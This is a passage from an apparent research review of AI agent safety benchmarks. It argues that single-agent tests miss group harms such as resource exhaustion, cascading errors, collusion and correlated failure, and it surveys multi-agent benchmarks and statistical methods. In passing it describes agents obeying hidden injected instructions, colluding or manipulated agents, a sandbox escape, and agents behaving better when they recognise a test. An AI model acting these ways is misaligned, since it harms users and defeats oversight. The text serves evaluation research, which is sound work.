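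Some of these definitions come close to describing a group harm. Compromising availability means disrupting the normal working of an application or system, which happens when ten agents empty a shared pool. But the definition requires an assistant that causes the disruption, and in the pool case no single agent does. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to shut down websites with outdated registrations, and it also shuts down one whose registration is up to date.

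Another failure mode is trusting a tool's output without checking it. In one test case, a tool returns a false infection rate of 50 per cent, and the agent repeats it without using a second tool that could check the source. A cascade could start this way, but the test ends when the agent answers the user, so it cannot show whether other agents would accept the figure.

ToolEmu (Ruan et al., 2024) tests for accidents when an agent uses tools for a well-meaning user. Its 144 cases cover nine kinds of risk, and GPT-4 simulates the tools so that testers do not have to build them. Li and colleagues classify ToolEmu under tool misuse and privacy, not under their category for multi-agent risks.

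Li and colleagues' multi-agent category is evidence against the claim that expert lists omit these harms. They compiled their ten categories from the research literature, and this one covers collusion, cascading failures, leaks between contexts, unintended harmful group behaviour, and coordination failures. The ten OWASP codes that the Agent Incident Registry uses also include tampering with messages between agents.

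| List | Who wrote it | Categories and their origin | Categories that need a second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | Gray Swan AI, UK AI Security Institute and universities | 11 kinds of misuse, no source named | None |
| Agent-SafetyBench | Tsinghua University | 8 risks, adapted from lists for chatbots and agents | None |
| ToolEmu | Ruan and others | 9 kinds of risk from tool use | None, going by Li and colleagues' coding |
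| Li and colleagues | Researchers at three universities | 10 categories, compiled from research on agent safety | One, multi-agent risks |
| OWASP codes | A software-security organisation | 10 codes for agent security | One, tampering with messages between agents; cascading failures can also involve several agents |

A list can also cover group harms without a separate category. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes six catastrophic risks along seven dimensions. One dimension, "polarity", records whether a harm comes from a single agent or from interaction between several. A test writer who used it would have to consider a group version of every harm on the list. The writer could still conclude that one agent is enough to cause the harm, as Chin does for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

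The three benchmarks therefore do omit these harms, but this does not show that expert lists in general omit them. They are also not three independent cases, because Zhang and colleagues took some of their test cases from ToolEmu.

### Why the early lists omit them

Agent-SafetyBench took part of its list of harms from chatbot safety. Its developers, Zhang and colleagues, combined an existing list of unsafe kinds of text with lists of unsafe actions from two earlier agent benchmarks, R-Judge and HAICOSYSTEM. For their category of unsafe information produced without tools, they combined 50 harmful questions from an older collection with 20 jailbreak templates, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. A chatbot test usually involves one model and one user, so categories written for it have no obvious place for a second agent.

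For AgentHarm, the same explanation is an inference. Categories such as hate and self-harm resemble a chatbot's content rules, and Andriushchenko and colleagues present their work as an extension of research on chatbot jailbreaks. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) supports the connection with a rank correlation of 0.72 (95 per cent interval 0.17 to 0.97) between 19 models' AgentHarm scores and their resistance to jailbreaks. The correlation probably arises because both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, and it does not show where the categories came from.

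Agent-SafetyBench's failure modes omit failures between agents because its developers derived them from tests of single agents. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet separately on all 2,000 test cases, labelled the resulting 4,000 records, and summarised what had gone wrong. No record contained a second agent, so the summary could not include failures between agents. Inheritance from chatbots is a less direct cause and cannot be the whole explanation, because most of the benchmark's categories concern actions that a chatbot cannot take.

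The benchmark's grader, a small language model that labels each run safe or unsafe, was also trained on the same records. It agreed with human labels on 91.5 per cent of 200 sampled runs, compared with 75.5 per cent for GPT-4o. That accuracy applies to single-agent runs. If the grader were used on a group of agents, it would have to recognise harms that were absent from its training examples.

AgentHarm's threat model (its assumption about where danger comes from) also leaves no role for another agent. A malicious user makes a request, and the agent either refuses or carries it out. Andriushchenko and colleagues say that they test explicitly malicious requests. This focus explains much less about why the other two benchmarks omit these harms, since ToolEmu assumes a well-meaning user and most of Agent-SafetyBench's tests of actions contain no explicit jailbreak. Across the field, Li and colleagues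 found that only 4 of 40 benchmarks rely mainly on harmful requests from users, while 13 rely on malicious content in the agent's environment.

Developers may also have given priority to single-agent problems because those were far from solved. None of the 16 agents that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2024 scored above 60 per cent. Starting with these problems also makes sense because, as Gradient Institute points out, a multi-agent system remains exposed to every failure of its individual members. Chin observes that people commonly think of AI risk as involving one independent agent, and that leading AI companies typically assess weapons, cyber offence and sudden loss of control.

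This explanation is partly documented. Zhang and colleagues aimed to cover "the most prevalent safety concerns", which favours harms that are already common. But neither they nor Andriushchenko and colleagues say they considered multi-agent harms and postponed them.

The rarity of multi-agent systems in 2024 is a weaker explanation for this omission than it seems. Agent-SafetyBench includes tools that did not exist, such as "MindCloning" and "PersonalizedDreamWeaver", to prepare for new uses of AI, yet it tests only one agent at a time.

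Zhang and colleagues also merged categories from other lists, although there is no evidence that this removed a multi-agent category. They combined R-Judge's "financial loss" and "property damage" into property loss, and "ethics and morality" and "illegal activities" into a single category. HAICOSYSTEM's "societal risks", a name that could have covered many group harms, corresponds to spreading misinformation in their list. They also labelled each test case with only the risk it was most likely to trigger, even when several applied. *R-Judge* (2024) similarly assigns each case to the most relevant setting, such as finance or the web, when several overlap.

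Such rules could still hide group harms in future. If someone added the shared pool case to Agent-SafetyBench, its single risk label would probably be compromised availability. A reader who counted cases by label could not tell that the harm in this one required ten agents.

### Perfect scores and certain failure

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing the next action from what it has seen. A single-agent test runs one policy π many times in a fixed environment *E* to estimate the probability of harm, *h*(π, *E*). In a group, the probability of harm is *h*(π₁, …, πₙ, *G*, *E*), where *G* describes which agents can affect which others. The single-agent test involves only one policy and no connections between agents, so measuring *h*(π, *E*) more precisely does not give the probability of harm in a group.

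The shared pool shows that no formula can calculate a group's failure rate from its agents' separate scores. Ten agents that always draw their limit of 15 units pass every separate trial, but together they always exhaust the pool. Ten agents that always draw 10 units also pass every separate trial, and they never fail as a group because the pool is exactly large enough for them. Since every agent in both groups has a perfect score, any formula based on those scores would give both groups the same failure rate.

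People might still combine the scores as if the agents failed independently. If each of ten agents has a 1 per cent chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent. If all ten have perfect scores, the formula gives zero. In the group whose agents draw 15 units each, the observed failure rate is 100 per cent, so all of it is an interaction effect, meaning harm beyond what the agents' separate rates predict.

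A tester could predict the shortage by using the logs instead of the scores, because the logs record how much each agent draws, but the tester would also need to know the number of agents and the size of the pool. This works only if agents behave the same way in a group as they do alone.

Suppose an agent draws 10 units from a shared pool if nobody else has used it and 15 if somebody has. Alone, it always draws 10, so its log matches that of an agent whose rule is to always draw 10. If ten such agents share a pool of 100 units, the first draws 10, the next six draw 15 each, and the last three find the pool empty. Even complete records of each agent acting alone could not distinguish this group from a harmless one. A tester would have to read the agent's rule or run the agent after somebody else had drawn from the pool.

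A practical definition of safety has the same gap. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, suggest measuring safety by the probability that an agent receives an input that leads it to request a dangerous program within a set number of steps. This probability depends on how often each input occurs. In a single-agent test, the test writer chooses the inputs. In a group, many of an agent's inputs are other agents' outputs, so replacing one member can change how safe the others are even if their policies stay the same.

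Harm can also depend on which capabilities are combined rather than on their total. *Safety is Non-Compositional* proves that this can happen with only three capabilities, one of which requires both of the others. In the earlier example of the filing agent and the correspondence agent, the three would be reading customer records, sending email outside the company, and leaking a record. A diagram that only draws arrows from one capability to another cannot show that leaking a record requires both of the other capabilities, so a security team relying on it would miss the leak.

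These proofs show that testing agents separately cannot guarantee a group's safety. Separate tests could still help predict it, because an agent that is careful alone may also tend to be careful in a group. But single-agent tests are poor predictors even of one another. *Safety, or Just Capability?* found that R-Judge, AgentHarm and InjecAgent (a test of resistance to hidden instructions) ranked the same 18 models differently. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four benchmarks and found that agreement between the rankings was 0.10, where 1 is perfect. Some disagreement is natural because the benchmarks measure different behaviours, but agreement this low gives little reason to expect one agent's score to predict how a group will behave.

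How much a single-agent test misses depends on what interaction contributes to the harm. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, distinguish four possibilities:

- Interaction makes no real difference, as when an agent obeys a hidden instruction to send out a password. A single-agent test can measure this harm properly.
- Interaction makes an existing harm worse, as when the agent also forwards the instruction to colleagues. A single-agent test can find the weakness but will underestimate the damage.
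- The harm appears only when agents or steps combine, as with the leaked customer record. Each agent passes alone.
- The harm consists of a relationship between agents, as with collusion. A single-agent test cannot define it, let alone measure it.

The possibilities also call for different experiments. In the first three, a tester can cut the connection between the agents and see whether the harm stays the same, shrinks or disappears. In collusion, cutting the connection leaves nothing to measure, so the tester has to keep the agents connected and change something about their relationship, such as whether they have a private channel.

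*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) tests single agents with the same task format, access checks and scoring as its groups of agents, but marks two of its measures "not applicable" for the single agents. This is more informative than giving them a perfect score, which could lead readers to think the single agents had been tested on those measures and passed.

### How scoring and resets remove the remaining evidence

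According to Li and colleagues, 16 of the 40 benchmarks check whether an agent performed a particular prohibited action. InjecAgent, for example, checks whether the agent called the attacker's tool. This kind of check can detect an agent that draws 16 units when its limit is 15, but not ten agents that together request more than the pool holds, because the excess appears only in the total of their requests.

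Grading the outcome is better only if the outcome includes what other agents did. A grader that inspects the pool after one agent has drawn 15 units will find 85 left. AgentHarm scores whether the agent completes a harmful task, mostly by checking the agent's own tool calls. For the fake passport, it checks whether the agent called the right tools in the right order, wrote to the right address and asked for a passport in the right name.

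If a tester added a second agent to AgentHarm, the two agents could not use the benchmark's tools to warn, mislead or obstruct each other. Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote the tools as separate functions without side effects, which makes the benchmark easy and safe to run. For example, the email tool returns a confirmation message, but no email reaches an inbox.

Resetting the environment between trials removes another sign of the harm. If a tester runs the ten agents one after another and restores the pool to 100 units each time, each agent finds a full pool and leaves 85 units behind. The tester never sees that the ten agents together would take 150 units. Without the resets, the tester would see the pool run short.

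Testers have a good reason to reset between agents. Otherwise an agent's result would depend on its place in the queue, and testers could not treat the trials as independent when calculating an error rate. A tester who saw the eighth agent fail for lack of units might even report a fault in the test harness and fix it by adding a reset. An easy check would be to run the agents with and without resets. If results are much worse without them, the agents affect one another through something they share, and a proper group test is worth the effort.

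### Scripted co-players

A single-agent test can include a scripted co-player, which the tester treats as part of the environment. This works well for finding out how one agent responds to a known situation. For instance, testers would see an agent draw more after somebody else has used the pool as soon as a script made one withdrawal. A script also takes few resources to run and behaves the same way every time, so testers can compare models fairly.

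Scripted tests can help predict some group harms. If a scripted colleague sends the agent a false claim, the tester can measure how often the agent accepts it and passes it on. That rate is the acceptance probability in the earlier calculation of how errors spread through a network. To predict the spread, the tester also needs to know how the agents are connected.

Testing an agent against a fixed script does not reveal harms that come from agents adapting to each other, because the script does not respond to the agent's moves. Suppose an agent drawing from a shared pool of 100 units takes 10 if it is first, and otherwise takes one more than the largest withdrawal so far, up to a limit of 15. If the script draws 10, the agent draws 11 and 79 units remain, which is not alarming. But if ten copies of the agent share the pool, the first seven draw 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15 and 15, which leaves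 10 units for the eighth and none for the last two.

A tester could write nine scripts that draw exactly what nine real agents would draw, but would first have to run the real group to find out what that is. Replaying a recorded group has a similar limit. If the tenth agent behaves differently from the one in the recording, the other nine don't react, so the replay no longer reliably shows what the group would do.

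Replacing the script with a language model lets the co-player adapt but introduces new errors. In ToolEmu, where a model imitates tools, human reviewers confirmed only 68.8 per cent of the failures the test identified. An imitated co-player could produce false alarms too. A test with an adaptive co-player is a multi-agent test, even if its designers don't call it one, but it will still miss group harms if the grader checks only the agent under test.

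### Testing the group as one agent

The tester can also treat all ten agents as one large agent. This is mathematically sound, because the ten policies and their connections determine a single policy for the group. It also works in practice for a company that owns every agent and keeps the membership fixed. The company can run all ten on a copy of the pool, check what is left at the end, and find the shortage in the first trial.

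The result of testing a group of agents applies only to that group. Gradient Institute advises retesting any agent after a software update, and warns that an update such as a new model version can change how the whole system behaves. If a company updates each of its ten agents once a month, on different days, it creates 120 versions of the group in a year. If each of the ten roles could also use any of five models, 50 tests would cover every model in every role separately, but there would be 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible groups. Testers can try only a sample of these, and may miss a rare dangerous combination.

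Proving that agents are safe is even harder. Franco and Gershenson consider a tester who can observe how an agent responds to any situation but cannot read its code. If the agent's memory holds *L* entries, each with *k* possible values, the tester needs at least *k*^*L* + *L* − 1 observations to be certain in every case whether the agent will make a dangerous request. With ten entries and two possible values, that is 1,033 observations. If ten such agents together behave like one agent with 100 entries, the figure is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. This limit applies to certainty in the worst case. A benchmark that estimates how often a group fails under ordinary conditions needs far fewer trials, so testing groups is still worthwhile.

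Testers miss some harms when they treat several agents as one. Treated as one agent, the two petrol stations in the earlier example are a single seller choosing its more profitable price, so there is nobody to collude with. Testers can also miss conflict, because a good total can hide a heavy loss for one principal. They can test all the agents together, but the grader still needs separate records of what each agent did and who gained or lost.

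Running the agents together in advance is least useful when nobody controls which agents take part. A company cannot test the agents of unknown customers and competitors beforehand, and it may not know how many there will be. Yang and colleagues examined 44 evaluations of multi-agent security and found that 42 use a fixed set of agents. The other two allow limited additions, all under one administrator.

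Yang and colleagues point out that a claim about how many dishonest members a group can tolerate depends on who may join. Suppose a test shows that a group of ten makes sound decisions as long as at most one member is dishonest. An attacker who controls one member and can register nine more can control 10 of the resulting 19, a majority. Even a flawless test of the original ten would not show that the group of 19 makes sound decisions.

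## What multi-agent safety benchmarks measure and miss

Testers can avoid many of the problems with single-agent tests by running several agents together, as a fair number of benchmarks do. Of the 40 benchmarks that Li and colleagues surveyed, nine focus on multi-agent risks, more than on any other category. Seven focus on memory risks, the second most common category, and none focus on robustness, which includes whether an agent behaves consistently when small details change.

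The researchers searched databases of papers between January and March 2026, followed citations from well-known benchmarks and went through the proceedings of five conferences. They included a benchmark if its agents used tools, ran code or acted in an environment, if it explicitly measured safety, and if others could reproduce it. The 40 they included date from April 2023 to March 2026.

The survey's first author read each paper and judged whether each of the ten risks was a main focus, a side issue or absent. Three language models then reviewed these judgements and suggested no change to 99.1 per cent of them. Li and colleagues caution that this figure probably overstates the coding's reliability, because the models saw the existing answers, and that the review does not replace a second human coder. The count of nine is still probably sound, since a benchmark that runs several agents is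 easy to recognise.

Only two of the nine benchmarks (22 per cent) had passed peer review by early 2026, compared with 17 of all 40. All nine run in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and give agents a fixed set of tools, which makes some group behaviour unlikely to appear. For example, agents with a few narrow tools could hardly have set up the message board behind the Hugging Face attack.

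Six of the nine also measure only safety, not whether the agents do their legitimate work, so a group that refuses every task can look as safe as one that does every task carefully.

### Which harms the nine cover

Five of the nine are ColludeBench, Colosseum, AgentLeak, MAGPIE and SafeAgents, whose results earlier sections describe. Li and colleagues summarise the other four:

- PsySafe gives one or more agents a malicious personality and measures whether the rest of the group follows. Under one attack, groups running GPT-3.5 behaved dangerously in 98 to 100 per cent of cases, even on safe tasks.
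- MultiAgentFraudBench puts cooperating fraudsters on a simulated social platform. When they colluded, they defrauded 41 per cent of the population, roughly double the rate without collusion.
- BAD-ACTS plants a hostile agent in a team and measures how often it can manipulate the others into one of 188 harmful actions. Success rates ranged from 3 to 53 per cent.
- TAMAS has 300 test cases covering six kinds of attack, including impersonation and colluding agents.

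The table divides the survey's multi-agent category by type of harm, using the descriptions of each benchmark. The survey itself does not make this division. "Partly" means a benchmark tests a special case of the harm or records it as a by-product.

| Benchmark | Miscoordination | Conflict | Collusion | Cascades | Correlated failure | Group-produced harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsySafe | – | – | – | Partly | – | Yes |
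| AgentLeak | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| MultiAgentFraudBench | – | – | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| ColludeBench | – | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Colosseum | – | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| MAGPIE | – | Partly | – | – | – | Yes |
| BAD-ACTS | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| SafeAgents | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| TAMAS | – | – | Partly | – | – | Yes |

The columns for miscoordination and correlated failure are empty. Conflict has one partial entry, because MAGPIE's agents sometimes fail to agree on tasks that have a solution acceptable to all of them. Li and colleagues state that no benchmark tests cascading failures between agents. PsySafe comes closest because it tracks dangerous behaviour through a group, but that behaviour starts with an attack rather than a mistake.

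PsySafe, BAD-ACTS, SafeAgents and TAMAS all test what happens when somebody tries to make a group of agents do harm. Miscoordination, conflict and most cascades don't require an attacker, so tests built around one are likely to miss them.

Part of the gap also arises because Li and colleagues excluded from their survey benchmarks that measure only how well agents perform a task. In CooperBench, pairs of coding agents broke each other's features. The benchmark directly measures this miscoordination, but it would fall outside the survey because it counts completed tasks. Testers can still use it to measure miscoordination.

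### How GT-HarmBench turns risks into games

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, first published February 2026) tests both miscoordination and conflict. It turns entries from a large list of AI risks into 1,535 short dilemmas for two players. The survey does not include this benchmark, perhaps because the models it tests only recommend an action and never use a tool.

The benchmark starts from games in which two players each have two options. There are 144 strategically distinct games like this, and 12 of them are symmetric, meaning that both players face the same choice. Six of the 12 are the standard games in the table, and the other six are variations on them. The last column gives the average score of the 15 models tested.

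| Game | The players' problem | Scenarios | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each does better by defecting, but both lose if both defect | 490 | 47% |
| Chicken | Each wants the other to give way, and disaster follows if neither does | 379 | 77% |
| Stag hunt | Cooperating pays best if both do it, but acting alone is safer | 317 | 57% |
| Coordination | Both need to pick the same option | 180 | 80% |
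| Battle of the sexes | Both need to pick the same option but prefer different ones | 141 | 47% |
| No conflict | The best choice for each player is also best for the pair | 28 | 100% |

GPT-5.1 then classified 1,612 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that collects risks from many published lists. It labelled 604 of them (37.5 per cent) as involving several actors whose choices affect one another, and matched each of these to an average of about three games, producing 1,816 risk-game pairs.

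For each pair, GPT-5.1 wrote a scenario from both players' points of view, with payoffs between −10 and 10. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. GPT-5.1 also rated every scenario for realism and for how well it fitted its game, and the researchers kept the 1,535 that scored at least 8 out of 10 on both. As a check, two people read 30 scenarios without seeing the payoffs and agreed with each other on which game 26 of them described.

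The repository contains many risks that depend on interaction, but the figure of 604 does not show how many depend on interaction between AI agents, because the actors in these entries need not be AI agents. In the weapons scenario, the actors are two governments, and the model only advises one of them. The researchers also told GPT-5.1 to match risks to games generously.

In the main test, the same model chose for both players. A pair succeeded if its choices gave the highest total payoff, which happened in 61 per cent of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 did best at 87 per cent and Qwen3 30B worst at 33 per cent. Generally more capable models did not consistently score higher. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier.

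The way the games were presented affected scores considerably. Adding the numerical payoffs to the stories lowered success in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken by 10.6 points on average. When given only the payoffs, models defected in about 91 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas. In the Coordination games, putting the options in random order lowered scores by 10.5 points, because some models tend to pick whichever comes first. Two copies of such a model coordinate only if they see the same list in the same order, and agents at different companies may not.

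### Interventions that exist only in the prompt

Cobben and colleagues also tested five ways to improve the outcome, using six of the models. They told the players they could exchange messages, sign binding contracts, face penalties for breaking an agreement, pay each other, or get advice from a trusted mediator. Contracts raised the success rate by 3 percentage points from a baseline of 62 per cent, and the mediator raised it by 31.

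These interventions were text added to the prompt, so no mediator or court existed. The mediator's text includes a recommended action, and some of its large benefit may come from models simply following it. A real mediator would have to work out the right recommendation and persuade agents from rival companies to trust it.

Two of the interventions, contracts and messages, helped on average but made outcomes much worse in Chicken. When models were told that the other side would give way, they often chose not to give way themselves. The share of games that ended in disaster rose from 6 per cent to 38 per cent with contracts and to 26 per cent with messages.

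### What two-player, one-shot games leave out

Neither player in GT-HarmBench sees the other's move before choosing, so testers can collect each model's answers separately and pair them afterwards. This makes the test easy to run, but it also prevents the agents from adapting to each other. The benchmark can therefore show when two models' choices produce a bad joint outcome, but not retaliation, escalation or an error passing from one agent to another.

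The researchers acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't cover repeated games, private information or sequential moves. Repetition could improve the results by making cooperation worthwhile, as in the earlier database example, but it could also worsen them. The agents in Anthropic's programming experiment spent hours building increasingly aggressive programs against one another, and a test with a single choice between "cooperate" and "defect" can't measure that kind of escalation.

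Cobben and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to games with many players. They suggest treating a two-player game as a slice of a larger one, with the other players' behaviour held fixed. This works for some games but fails for the overloaded server discussed earlier, where an extra batch of requests gives its sender 1 and takes 0.2 from each of the ten companies. Each company ends up with −1 if all ten send a batch, compared with 0 if none does.

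Suppose eight of the ten always send. If the remaining two also send, each gets −1. If both hold back, each gets −1.6, because the other eight batches still harm them and they earn nothing. Sending is therefore the best joint choice for this pair. A two-player benchmark would count it as the socially beneficial answer, although all ten are worse off when everyone sends.

Using the same model for both players also hides some failures. When different models played each other, scores were 6 points lower on average, and most of the drop was in the scores of the most cooperative models. A company choosing a model by its score against a copy of itself could pick one that does badly against less cooperative models.

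### Newer tests of the missing harms

Researchers have begun to test for the harms in the empty columns. Hayler and colleagues test for miscoordination with signalling games, pairing models that have had no chance to agree on a convention. In March 2026, Huang and colleagues published 15 simulations, including one in which agents compete for a shared resource.

To study cascades, Yu and colleagues measured how far an error spreads through six kinds of team. *Hallucination Cascade* follows false claims along chains of two, three, five and seven agents, and records whether later agents correct, weaken, repeat or amplify each claim. This matters because two chains might have the same final accuracy even though one makes few errors and the other makes many errors and many corrections. The second chain would be more vulnerable to losing the agent that makes the corrections.

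These tests measure accuracy, not harm. Gradient Institute suggests a way to connect the two, using its example of a forecast misread as 105,000 units. Testers would put the wrong number into a simulated supply chain and add up what the company would waste on materials, overtime and transport. They would then show the resulting plans to a supply chain manager and time how long the manager takes to trace the problem to the misread number.

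Researchers have also studied correlated failure. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had agents forecast the answers to 50 questions and measured how strongly their errors correlated. If the errors of *N* agents have an average correlation of ρ, the group is equivalent to about *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. The correlation was 0.68 among agents running the same model and 0.40 among agents running different models, which made ten agents equivalent to about 1.4 and 2.2 independent forecasters, respectively. A market of ten honest agents running the same model was right 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.2 per cent for a single agent, a difference within the margin of error.

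Buying models from several companies may not prevent correlated errors. In the simulated markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), the errors of two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than those of two weak models from one company. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also describes the number of providers as a weak guide to independence, and recommends comparing the behavior of the particular models in a system. Both sets of results concern forecasting and trading, so it is unclear whether the errors of agents that review software or approve payments would be similarly correlated.

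### Measuring an interaction effect

A benchmark that runs many agents may not show how much of the harm comes from their interaction. To measure this, a tester needs to predict how often the group would fail without interaction and compare that prediction with the observed failure rate.

Suppose three agents each fail in 2 per cent of runs when tested alone, and the group fails if any of them does. If the agents fail independently, all three succeed with probability 0.98³, or 94.1 per cent, so the predicted failure rate is 5.9 per cent. In 300 test runs, the group fails 42 times, or 14 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval is approximately 0.14 ± 1.96 × √(0.14 × 0.86/300), or 14 per cent plus or minus 4 percentage points. The interaction effect is the observed rate minus the predicted rate, about 8 percentage points.

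The prediction is also uncertain. If the tester estimated each agent's 2 per cent from 300 separate runs, the prediction of 5.9 per cent has a margin of about 2.6 points. Combining the two margins gives an excess of between 3 and 13 points, so the effect is probably real, but its size is still uncertain. Measuring small effects takes many more runs. If the group failed 8 per cent of the time, narrowing the margin on that figure alone to 2 points would take about 700 runs.

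Correlated errors cannot explain an excess of this kind. When three agents each fail 2 per cent of the time and do not interact, the group's failure rate must lie between 2 per cent, if they always fail on the same cases, and 6 per cent, if they never fail on the same case. A rate of 14 per cent is far above that range.

This reasoning does not hold for three reviewers who decide by majority vote, because correlated errors make the majority less accurate even if the reviewers never communicate. If each reviewer is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, the majority is wrong in about 0.12 per cent if their errors are independent and in 2 per cent if they always err together. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a real example of three conventional machine-learning programs whose joint error rate was 3.53 times the rate expected from independent errors. A tester who compared a voting group's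 error rate with the rate expected from independent errors could mistake correlated errors for an effect of communication.

A better comparison is to run the same three agents on the same cases without any links between them, which means removing shared files, budgets and queues as well as messages. Any correlation between their errors remains, so any difference between the linked and unlinked results must come from the links. If the linked agents reach a wrong majority in 5 per cent of cases and the unlinked agents in 2 per cent, the links have added 3 percentage points, and correlation accounts for most of the remaining 2.

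The interaction effect can also be negative. Suppose the three agents in the first example failed as a group in only 1 per cent of runs. Correlated errors could not explain the low rate, because without interaction the group would fail in at least 2 per cent of runs. The agents would have to be preventing or correcting some of one another's mistakes. A benchmark that reports only a group's failure rate would not show this benefit.

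### What has to stay the same

The comparison is fair only if the agents have the same models, instructions, tools, test harness and starting conditions alone and together, and the grader uses the same definition of failure. *AgentS4D* (2026) tested 20 combinations of harness and model and found that safety depended on the pairing. If a tester ran the single agents in one harness and the group in another, the difference in harness could account for some of the 8 points.

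The amount of work each agent does is easy to overlook. Suppose each agent takes 10 steps alone but 30 in the group, because it also has to read and answer messages. If the risk per step stays the same, each agent's chance of failing rises from 2 to 5.9 per cent, and the prediction for the group becomes 1 − 0.98⁹, or 16.6 per cent, slightly above the observed 14 per cent. Longer runs would then explain the whole excess, although one could argue that the extra steps are themselves an effect of interaction.

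A tester should therefore also give the whole job to one agent with the group's total budget, as CooperBench did in its single-agent condition. If that agent fails as often as the group, the failures come from the job's difficulty or length, not from having several agents. Gradient Institute also recommends comparing a group with single agents, human teams, the best possible solution where testers know it, and the system's own past performance.

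### Co-players, networks and run length

An interaction effect is measured in one group of agents under one set of conditions. Replacing a single agent can change the effect, as the lower scores between different models in GT-HarmBench suggest. Testers can report results for a range of co-players, including copies of the tested agent, other models, and agents that behave badly. An average of these results is useful only if the co-players resemble the mix of agents that the tested agent will meet, so the result for the worst pairing is worth reporting separately.

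Pierucci and colleagues cite research showing that the way agents are connected also affects how they behave in prisoner's dilemmas and when sharing public goods. Three agents in a one-way chain have two links, while three agents that all read one another have six. If a test uses the chain but a company deploys the fully connected version, errors can spread along three times as many links and return to the agent that made them.

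The length of a run can change the result even more. If the 14 per cent came from runs of 10 rounds and the risk in each round stays constant, the group would fail in 53 per cent of 50-round runs (1 − 0.86⁵), while the prediction from the separate rates would rise from 5.9 to about 26 per cent. The interaction effect would grow from 8 to 27 percentage points even though the agents had not changed.

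The risk often changes during a run. In the energy experiment, overuse took several rounds to do damage, so a three-round test could have missed the damage. A long test can also reveal recovery, as when Anthropic's programming agents were in conflict for a while and then agreed to stop. A result therefore means little unless the tester reports how long the runs lasted.

### From simulation to deployment

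Gradient Institute recommends testing in stages, so that a failure does as little damage as possible when it first appears. Testers start with simple simulations of particular problems, such as agents having to share a scarce resource. They then move to a sandbox that imitates the real environment, followed by a small real-world pilot with additional controls and close human supervision. Full deployment comes last, with monitoring for known failures and ways for people to report unexpected ones.

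Results from each stage should agree with those from the previous stage. If they don't, the institute advises finding out why before moving on. It also advises configuring the agents in a simulation exactly as they will be deployed, since rewording a prompt or adding a tool can in effect create a different agent. Repeating the test with slightly reworded prompts shows how fragile a result is.

Simulations differ from real use in ways that could hide a problem. They tend to be short, offer fewer tools, and provide neat information where real agents would have to read messy documents. A detailed simulation can also mislead. It may look realistic but not match the company that wants to use the agents, because nobody has measured how often that company's suppliers are late or its staff ignore a warning.

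To allow for this, Gradient Institute suggests multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor, which should be larger for complex systems than for well-understood ones. A rate of 1 per cent and a factor of 5 would give an estimate of 5 per cent. The method can fail when the simulated rate is too high or zero. A rate of 14 per cent and a factor of 10 would give 140 per cent, which is impossible, and a rate of zero stays at zero whatever the factor. If 300 simulated runs produce no failures, it is safer to apply the factor to the highest rate compatible with that result, about 1 per cent.

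Finding the right factor requires comparing simulations with what later happened in real deployments, so no formula can supply it. Li and colleagues report that nobody has checked the benchmarks in their survey against data from real incidents. They also observe that more realistic tests tend to find more unsafe behaviour. OpenAgentSafety, which uses real tools, found unsafe behaviour in 50 to 86 per cent of vulnerable tasks, while ToolEmu, which imitates tools, reported failures 23.9 per cent of the time even for its safest agent. The two benchmarks use different tasks and models, so the difference does not measure the effect of realism alone.

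Agents that recognise a test might also behave better than usual. Cobben and colleagues had a language model read the reasoning of ten models for signs of this and found them in only 0.34 per cent of cases. But Gradient Institute warns that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. An agent could therefore respond to a test's artificial look without mentioning it.

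A sandbox can also fail to contain the agents, as OpenAI's did before the attack on Hugging Face. Staged testing relies on the early stages being safe, so testers need to check for unplanned links between agents from the start, even when testing single agents.

A pilot provides the first chance to compare a simulation with reality, but the additional supervision can distort the comparison. Suppose a group of agents fails in 14 per cent of simulated runs but in only 5 of 100 pilot runs. The simulation may have overestimated the failure rate, or the supervisors may have prevented some failures. If they prevented failures in nine other runs, the pilot's failure rate without them would have been 14 per cent, the same as in the simulation, and the company should expect that rate once the supervisors leave.
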